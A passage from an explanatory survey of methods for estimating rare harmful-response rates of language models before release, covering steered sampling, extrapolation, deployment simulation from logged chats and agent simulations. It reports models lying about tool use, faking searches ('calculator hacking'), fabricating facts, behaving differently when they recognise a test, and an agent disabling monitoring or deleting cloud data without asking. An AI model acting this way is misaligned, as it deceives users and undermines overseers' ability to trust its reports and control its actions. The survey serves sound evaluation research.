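The researchers tuned the settings on a tenth of the 313 harmful requests described in the first section, then drew 1,000 steered responses per request and compared them with 10,000 ordinary ones. They did this for Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4. The steered estimates generally agreed with the ordinary ones. The 10- to 20-fold saving mentioned in the first section corresponds to a w_h of roughly 0.05 to 0.1 under the variance formula.

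They report that 500 samples can be enough for a harm probability of about 10^-4. Ordinary sampling would find 0.05 harmful responses in 500, on average. For a standard error of 30%, w_h would have to be 0.0045, so the steering must make the model's harmful responses more than 200 times as common, by a similar factor for each. Old logs would contain the new model's harmful responses at such evenly raised rates only by luck.

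The method also worked on ordinary but leading questions that could prompt flattery or invented facts, in tests on two of the models with 20 questions for each trait. Its advantage over ordinary sampling was greater for flattery, the rarer trait.

In a further experiment, Grok-3 wrote 25 paraphrases of each harmful request, without trying to bypass safeguards. The probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability went from about 1 in a million to 19%. A harm rate measured on one wording of each request can therefore be a poor estimate of the rate across the wordings users choose.

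The estimates agreed with ordinary sampling, but Angell and colleagues left out of that comparison every request for which 10,000 ordinary responses contained no harm. This excluded 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B and 26% for Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of accuracy below about 10^-4, although the paper reports estimates as low as 5 in a trillion. The researchers also acknowledge that the method needs access to the model's internals, that the automated judge makes mistakes, and that they tested only single responses from models that don't reason before answering.

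Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, reran the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per estimate and found much larger errors:

| Category of request | Rate from 10,000 ordinary responses | Harmful share of steered responses | Error of the steered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.34% | 31% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 1.88% | 44% |
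| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.39% | 129% |

This may be because the steered model was harmful less often than the original in two categories, as the third column shows, so it worked poorly as an unsafe copy. That is weak evidence against steering itself, but it means the saving depends on tuning that other researchers may not reproduce. These harms were also common enough for 1,024 ordinary responses to contain about 27, 39 and 3 cases, so an elaborate method would help little in the first two categories.

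Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that samples only from the original model. It generates many responses in parallel, pauses at intervals, and groups the unfinished texts by the model's internal state. It then copies texts from groups that have few, dividing each text's weight among its copies, and drops some texts from groups that have many. The estimate is unbiased however the texts are grouped. Its errors in the three categories were 14%, 16% and 26%.

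Yang and colleagues estimate the probabilities of even rarer events by adjusting the model's parameters instead of its activations. They trained copies of GPT-2 Small and of a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters to produce a chosen event more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. Unlike Angell and colleagues, they need no examples of the event to start. For events with probabilities from 10^-7 to 10^-9, such as the appearance of particular tokens, the method reduced the computation needed by an average factor of more than 800, including training. With 128 samples from GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than 10^-7 came within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. This precision is modest but far better than that of ordinary sampling, which would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

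### When the definition of harm changes

Inherited logs have one advantage over purpose-built samples because nobody built them around a particular definition of harm. To test what happens when a definition widens, Liu and colleagues generated stories with a small model, counted those above a toxicity threshold, and then lowered the threshold without drawing new samples. The true rate rose from 0.44 to 2.9 per 10,000. Estimates from samples steered toward toxic stories had been within 3% of the original rate but were 58% too low for the wider one, because the steering had concentrated on the worst stories and neglected the milder ones that now counted. Estimates from the original model's own weighted stories stayed within 15% of the true rate.

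A developer who regrades old logs under a wider policy does not face that particular bias. The logs contain the responses newly counted as harmful at whatever rate the old versions produced them, so there may be plenty or none.

### Extrapolating to harm that nobody has observed

When the logs contain no harmful cases, another option is to measure something more common and extrapolate. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared this approach with importance sampling on transformers of one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a random input would make a chosen token the model's most probable next token. Wu and Hilton chose tokens for which this frequency was between 10^-9 and 10^-5, measured it using about 4 billion inputs, and limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model.

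Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that triggered the token and reweighting them. The other two fitted a distribution to the model's activations or output scores on ordinary inputs and estimated the probability from its tail, so they needed no examples of the event. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. The inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens and the output was a single token chosen without sampling, so only the inputs were random. A harm rate also averages over the random responses to each prompt, so these results are only a guide to method for estimating it.

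Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same problem and stressed that the search for triggering inputs often finds none and so gives an estimate of zero, which breaks any accuracy measure based on ratios. Wu and Hilton had avoided this by adjusting the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which no developer would have. Parulekar and Liu instead give a zero a large but finite penalty, and let the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Their own extrapolation method usually did best when both errors counted about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted much more. A release decision is closer to the second case, so an estimate of zero from a log with no harmful cases is about the worst estimate a developer could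 use.

Anthropic's forecasts, mentioned in the section on red-teaming, extrapolate across prompts. For each test query, the researchers find the probability p_x that the model responds harmfully and convert it to the score −log(−log p_x). The highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the researchers fit a line through the top ten to predict the probability of a harmful response to the riskiest query in a much larger deployment. Across all the settings tested for dangerous instructions, these predictions were off by a factor of about 50 on average. When made from 1,000 queries, forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful response in the whole deployment were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

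Most of those experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes only a single run of the model, and so missed every other way of giving the same instructions. The researchers suggested importance sampling as a way to measure the full probability with less computation, and Angell and colleagues later provided such a method. The forecasts also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same population.

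A more recent technique extrapolates across models. At each token, it blends the raw scores of the model under test and a less safe variant, with a share s for the tested model. At s = 0 only the variant generates the text, and harm is common. The harm rate falls as s rises, and once the rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line. If the rate were 30% at s = 0.5, 3% at 0.6 and 0.3% at 0.7, the line would reach 3 in a million at s = 1, where only the tested model generates the text. A 10% error in the slope would change that estimate by a factor of about 2.5.

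One test used Qwen 3 4B and a variant with its refusal direction removed. The task was to identify, among harmful requests the original model had refused 100 times out of 100, those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Extrapolation did this as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses, and better than importance sampling from the variant. However, the test measured only how well the methods ranked requests, and a method can rank them well while getting every rate wrong by the same factor. The straight line used for extrapolation is also only an observed regularity.

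A developer could use the least safe old version as the variant if it shares the candidate's vocabulary. The existing logs would supply only the point at s = 0, so the developer would have to generate new responses from the blends. The technique also has trouble with the same case as reweighting. If the old version hardly ever claims falsely to have run a test (harm B), blending in more of it makes that harm rarer. A line fitted to the weapon instructions, which remain common, would again give an estimate of about half the true rate.

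## Generating new responses instead of reweighting old ones

Most of the problems so far arise because the candidate did not write the responses in the logs. A developer who can run the candidate has a simple way out, which is to keep the logged prompts, discard the old responses and let the candidate answer. If ỹ_j is the candidate's new response to prompt x_j, the direct estimate from m prompts is

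R̂_direct = (1/m) Σ_j h(x_j, ỹ_j), where ỹ_j ~ π(·|x_j)

Generating new responses from the candidate model requires no weights, so the developer needs neither overlap with the earlier versions nor any model's propensities. Lies that only the candidate produces appear in the sample as often as it produces them. Long responses and hidden reasoning cause no trouble, because the candidate generates both. In Landesberg and Narayan's test on chat responses, direct estimates also ranked the models far more accurately than reweighted logs did.

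The direct estimate still needs prompts that resemble future traffic, a reliable grader and enough harmful cases. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, getting enough cases means generating about a million responses. Old logs can give a better estimate for a harm that training has made rarer, such as the weapon instructions in the previous section. But they often save less work than they seem to, because the developer has to regrade them after a change of policy or grader, and grading a million old responses takes about as much work as grading a million new ones.

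### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues tested direct estimation on far more data than any published test of reweighting for language models. They drew user messages uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each conversation off after the chosen message and had the candidate model write the next response. An automated audit searched the new responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Fixed graders then measured how often each known kind occurred. After the release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast.

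The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It left out business customers, the API, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files, so its rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast rates for 20 categories, from hateful content to lying about tools. They registered forecasts before the release. After the release, they improved their software and registered a second set before anyone on the team had looked at the real outcomes.

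Deployment simulation was good at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Nine categories also had scores on OpenAI's challenging prompts, which gives 27 comparisons over three successive releases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. Over all 27, deployment simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16, so its advantage came from the large changes.

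The predicted rates were also close to the real ones, with a log-scale correlation of 0.91 over 60 pairs of category and release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every version. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a correlation with the real rates of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 when using GPT-5.2's rates as the prediction. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

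A formal test gave the same result. Williams and colleagues compared their GPT-5.4 forecasts with a baseline that keeps each rate unchanged from the previous version. The forecasts scored better in 11 of 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66). The April version of the analysis gave p = 0.20, but it contained a copying error in one old rate that favoured the forecasts. The forecasts scored better than rates derived from the challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this result as confirmatory because they corrected the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

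A few of the 20 categories show what lies behind the averages. The rates are per 100,000 responses:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

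The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The simulation also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would fall by half, but it rose. For calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, the forecast was 21 times too low. These three categories account for about nine-tenths of the net difference in the formal test, so the p-value provides little evidence about the other 17.

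The forecast was closer than the old rate to the real rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Developers can't use this to choose between the two estimates, since they don't know before the release which rates will change. But when deciding whether to release a model, they most need to know if a rate will rise, and they can't predict a rise by assuming the old rate will continue.

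### Environment error and prompt shift

Chance can't explain why the forecast for calculator hacking was too low. The forecast came from roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations. A rate of 35.2 per 100,000 should have produced about 70 cases in that many conversations, but the simulation found about three.

To locate errors like this one, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer again the prompts it had received after its release. The total error then splits into two factors:

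observed rate / forecast = (observed rate / rerun rate on GPT-5.4's prompts) × (rerun rate on GPT-5.4's prompts / forecast from GPT-5.2's prompts)

The factor in the first bracket compares the same model on the same traffic, live and simulated, so it measures how far the test environment differs from the real one. The other factor keeps the model and environment fixed and changes only the prompts. Environment error was the main source of error in the worst predictions, and without it the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that most of the environment error came from generating test responses with different software from the live product, which they have since fixed. Tools are harder to simulate, because a web search run today may not return what it returned last month.

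Reweighting doesn't avoid this problem, because the candidate's propensities also depend on the instructions and settings it will have after release.

Before release, the developer can use the old responses to check the simulation by rerunning an old version on its own logged prompts and comparing the new responses with the logged ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports such a comparison for GPT-5.4 and concludes that the simulated rates sometimes have significant biases. If the old version lied 20 times per 100,000 responses in real use but 10 times per 100,000 in the rerun, a developer might double the candidate's simulated rate. This correction assumes that the simulation lowers both versions' rates by the same factor, which is doubtful for behavior that involves a tool the two versions use differently.

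Prompt shift was smaller but is harder to remove. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. They suggest drawing prompts from the most recent traffic, although changes to the system prompt during each model's run may explain some of the variation.

A candidate might also behave better because it recognises a test. Tests built from old conversations seem hard to recognise, at least in ordinary chat. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for each group of traditional evaluations.

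Deployment simulation has its clearest advantage over reweighting when a misbehaviour is new. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues audited a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment and found that this would have exposed the behaviour before release, even though nobody had a category for it. This is a single retrospective example, and the behaviour was fairly common. An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new type of misbehaviour, and the researchers estimate that it would probably have caught any that occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 responses.

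### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outside researchers have no access to a company's prompts, so Williams and colleagues substituted 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, estimates were off by an average factor of 1.75 with recent private prompts and 2.44 with WildChat. Estimates from the public prompts were right about which of two models would do better on a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

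*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most connected with agents (models that carry out tasks through a series of tool calls) than in the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so they contain little of the long work with tools in which such failures arise. WildChat did reproduce GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate.

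Outsiders also usually can't read a model's hidden reasoning. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. The public prompts can therefore give a rough idea of which failures are common, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a rate is above or below a fixed limit.

### What new responses lack

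No user sees a new response generated for an old prompt, so if harm means that a user followed dangerous advice, complained, or had to restore files that the model deleted, only the old responses have labels. Human judgements of new responses can also be scarce when each one takes a specialist an hour. In these cases, the direct estimate can't replace the logs without a substitute for the missing labels.

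Old labels transfer most easily when the candidate is close to a logger. Suppose a small round of training leaves the harm rate unchanged and shifts the distribution of harmful responses by 0.25 nats in total. Under the normal approximation from the previous section, 1 + χ² is about 1.65, so a million old, already labeled responses are worth about 600,000 new ones. With a shift of 3 nats, they would be worth about 2,500.

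### Correcting an automated grader with old human labels

The doubly robust estimator uses both kinds of data. The developer generates N new responses and has an automated grader score them, then uses n old responses with human labels to correct the grader's errors:

R̂_DR = (1/N) Σ_j ĝ(x_j, ỹ_j) + (1/n) Σ_i w_i · [h(x_i, y_i) − ĝ(x_i, y_i)]

Here ĝ is the automated grader's score and h is the human label. This is the estimator of Kallus and colleagues, with the grader as the model of expected harm. An average over newly generated responses replaces their exact sum over every response the candidate could give.

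Suppose the grader flags 6% of the candidate's new responses. Among 2,000 old responses with human labels, the grader wrongly flagged 60 and missed 20. With all weights equal to 1, the correction is (20 − 60)/2,000, or minus 2 percentage points, and the estimate is 4%. Now suppose the candidate is half as likely as the old versions to write the responses that the grader wrongly flagged, and twice as likely to write the ones it missed. Those responses get weights of 0.5 and 2, so the correction is (40 − 30)/2,000, or plus half a point, and the estimate is 6.5%. The unweighted version is called prediction-powered inference, and it works only if the grader's average error is the same on old and new responses.

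The estimate is correct on average if either the automated grader or the weights are correct, but this offers limited protection for long text. Xiang and colleagues prove that when nearly all the weights in a sample are close to zero, the correction nearly vanishes, leaving the grader's uncorrected score. The developer may believe that 2,000 human labels have checked the grader when the labels have had almost no effect on the estimate. If people can label new responses, the developer can avoid this problem by randomly sampling the candidate's own output, which requires no weights.

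### OTROPE and matching by meaning

OTROPE, the embedding method of Xiang and colleagues described earlier, keeps this formula but replaces the probability ratios with weights based on meaning. It chooses the weights by optimal transport, which finds the way to move one set of points onto another with the smallest total distance, measured here in the embedding. Because the old responses can take any weights that add up to 1, each new response simply adds 1/N to the weight of the labelled response nearest to it, apart from some smoothing that the software adds. An old response that is nearest to 3% of the candidate's responses gets a weight of 3%, and one that is nearest to none of them gets zero.

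Each of the candidate's responses must have labelled responses near it in the embedding, and the grader's error must change smoothly in that region, as explained in the section on overlap. The old model need not have been likely to produce the candidate's exact words.

Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee is weak. Part of the error bound shrinks as n^(−1/d₀), where n is the number of labels and d₀ is roughly the number of independent ways the responses vary. If d₀ is 10, halving that part takes 1,024 times as many labels. This is a worst-case bound, so errors may fall faster in practice.

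That section gave the result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experiment on Chatbot Arena data used 1,600 human preferences about answers from Koala-13B, an early open chatbot, to estimate how often people would prefer GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo to a set of opponents. The true rates were 75.5% and 60.7%. Five small language models acted as automated judges, and the researchers combined their verdicts either with a trained model or by majority vote. The table gives the average error in percentage points:

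| Method | GPT-4, trained combination | GPT-4, majority vote | GPT-3.5-Turbo, trained combination | GPT-3.5-Turbo, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 41.4 | 41.4 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| Unweighted correction | 8.6 | 12.4 | 7.5 | 10.8 |
| Doubly robust | 8.8 | 13.0 | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| OTROPE | 4.9 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The doubly robust estimates are hardly better than the unweighted ones, which is consistent with the weights contributing little, although these weights came from a classifier rather than from real propensities. A single much larger judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, was off by 15.3 points for GPT-4 and 22.8 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. In another experiment, whose target was a mixture of Claude and human answers, the judges alone were off by 26 to 30 points and the matched human labels alone by 26, but combining them reduced the error to about 7 points.

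Xiang and colleagues also replaced their embedding with counts of words and word pairs, and they call the method reasonably robust to the change. The errors were small in three of four settings, but for GPT-4 with majority voting the error rose from 2.9 to 11.4 points, slightly worse than the doubly robust estimate. In their simulation, OTROPE's error grew with the distance between the two distributions, from about 6% of the true value at 2 nats to 54% at 50 nats. Exact importance weights did worse at both distances.

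None of these experiments measured a rare harm. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, most sets of 1,600 labelled responses would contain no harmful response. In those sets, the correction could remove some of the grader's false positives, but there would be no example of a harm that the grader had missed.

### When the model chooses from a few actions

Reweighting works much better when versions differ only in how they choose from a short list of actions. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* is a small example. The coach could search the web, run code, send an email or use no tool, and it could answer briefly or in detail, which makes eight possible actions. The underlying language model stayed the same, so each weight was the product of two ratios, one for the tool and one for the style, instead of several hundred. The study estimated the old probabilities with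 classifiers and capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them.

The logs came from seven students, who rated 280 of the coach's replies. On a combined measure of tool success, engagement and satisfaction, always using a tool scored 0.30, with a 95% interval from just above 0 to 0.52, and never using one scored 0.04. The effect differed greatly between groups. For users with little health knowledge but high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations. With seven people in four groups, this could easily reflect one person's taste. But any average harm rate, including one estimated directly, could miss harm concentrated in one group.

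A developer could use the same approach for a router, or for a rule that decides when to hand a conversation to a more cautious model. If the system makes that choice at random with recorded probabilities, the developer can use old logs to estimate how often harm would occur under a different rule, including harm in real user outcomes. This works only while the models that write the text stay the same.

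### Agents and simulated tools

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and the old log contains those results only for the steps the old version took. Running the candidate on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to generate the tool results when they simulated GPT-5.5's use as a coding agent inside OpenAI, starting from about 120,000 logged tasks.

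The simulator could read the original conversation, run commands in a copy of the code from the same date, look up real tool results from other conversations, and use network services with read-only access. A judge then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, where 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart. The method needs the old logs to build a realistic environment, but it doesn't reweight the responses in them.

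OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later use of this method on 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for seriously misaligned actions, such as disabling monitoring or deleting cloud data without asking, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 on the same tasks. The simulation was less convincing than in the earlier use. The judge mistook Astra's simulated continuations for real ones 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. On the tasks where neither model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The comparison therefore looks fairly reliable, but Astra's rate of 0.063% is a less reliable estimate of its rate in real use.

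A more ambitious option is to learn a model of the whole environment from the logs. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, train a model to generate, in compressed numerical form, the observation that would follow each of an agent's actions. The agent uses this observation to choose its next action, and the two alternate until the task ends, without running the real environment. A separate part of the model predicts the reward.

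Liu and colleagues tested this method in six configurations covering question answering, science tasks, household tasks and online shopping. Five of them used versions of one agent that acted at random 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, and the sixth pooled two agents. The method's estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with real performance, while ordinary importance sampling, whose weights spanned up to 30 orders of magnitude, averaged −0.61. However, ranking an agent above a more random copy of itself is easy, and with only five versions to rank, the 95% interval for the correlation in one configuration runs from −0.91 to 1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured ranking and not absolute values, but a developer with a limit on the harm rate needs the absolute value.

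### Oversampling risky prompts

Direct estimation requires generating many responses when harm is very rare. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. For such cases, Williams and colleagues suggest, but did not test, oversampling prompts that are likely to lead to misbehaviour and then correcting for the oversampling, which is importance sampling applied to prompts instead of responses.

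Suppose the pool holds M logged prompts and the developer selects prompt i with probability s_i. The candidate answers only the selected prompts, and the estimate is

R̂ = (1/M) Σ_{i selected} h(x_i, ỹ_i) / s_i

A prompt with one chance in 99 of selection counts 99 times when it is selected, so the estimate is unbiased as long as every prompt has some chance of selection. Unlike weights on whole responses, these weights don't depend on the length of the response, can't exceed 1 divided by the smallest s_i, and are known exactly because the developer sets the selection probabilities.

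Take a pool of 10 million prompts, a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 and a budget of 200,000 new responses. A uniform sample would contain two harmful responses on average, for a standard error of 71% of the rate. Now let a cheap classifier flag the riskiest 1% of the prompts. The candidate answers all 100,000 of those and a random 100,000 of the other 9.9 million:

| Share of the harm that comes from flagged prompts | Harmful responses expected | Standard error | Shortfall if the unflagged sample contains no harm |
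|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5 | 71% | 50% |
| 90% | 90.1 | 33% | 10% |
| 99% | 99.0 | 14% | 1% |

Sampling with a classifier that catches half the harm finds 25 times as many harmful responses as uniform sampling, but it doesn't estimate the harm rate any better. The harmful responses that the classifier misses rarely appear in the sample, and each one counts 99 times as much as one it catches. About 60% of such samples would contain none of the missed responses and would put the harm rate at about half its true value. This method improves the estimate more when the classifier misses less harm.

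The developer can use the old responses to build that classifier. Prompts that drew harmful responses from several earlier versions, and prompts similar to them, are good candidates for a high s_i. Choosing prompts poorly makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, so old labels and rough propensities that are too inaccurate for reweighting can still be good enough for choosing prompts. The developer could also combine this method with the unsafe samplers from the previous section, which make harm more frequent within each prompt.

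A classifier trained on old harm will tend to miss new kinds of harmful behavior. If the candidate has begun to lie about its tests on ordinary coding requests, nearly all of those prompts will be among the unflagged 9.9 million. This is a much milder version of the overlap problem because weights can't exceed 99, and the developer can reduce it further by allocating more of the budget to unflagged prompts. Sampling can't help with a tool that only the candidate has, or with a use that people will discover after the release, because no prompt in the pool would bring out the harm. For those risks, Williams and colleagues recommend investing in other tests before release.
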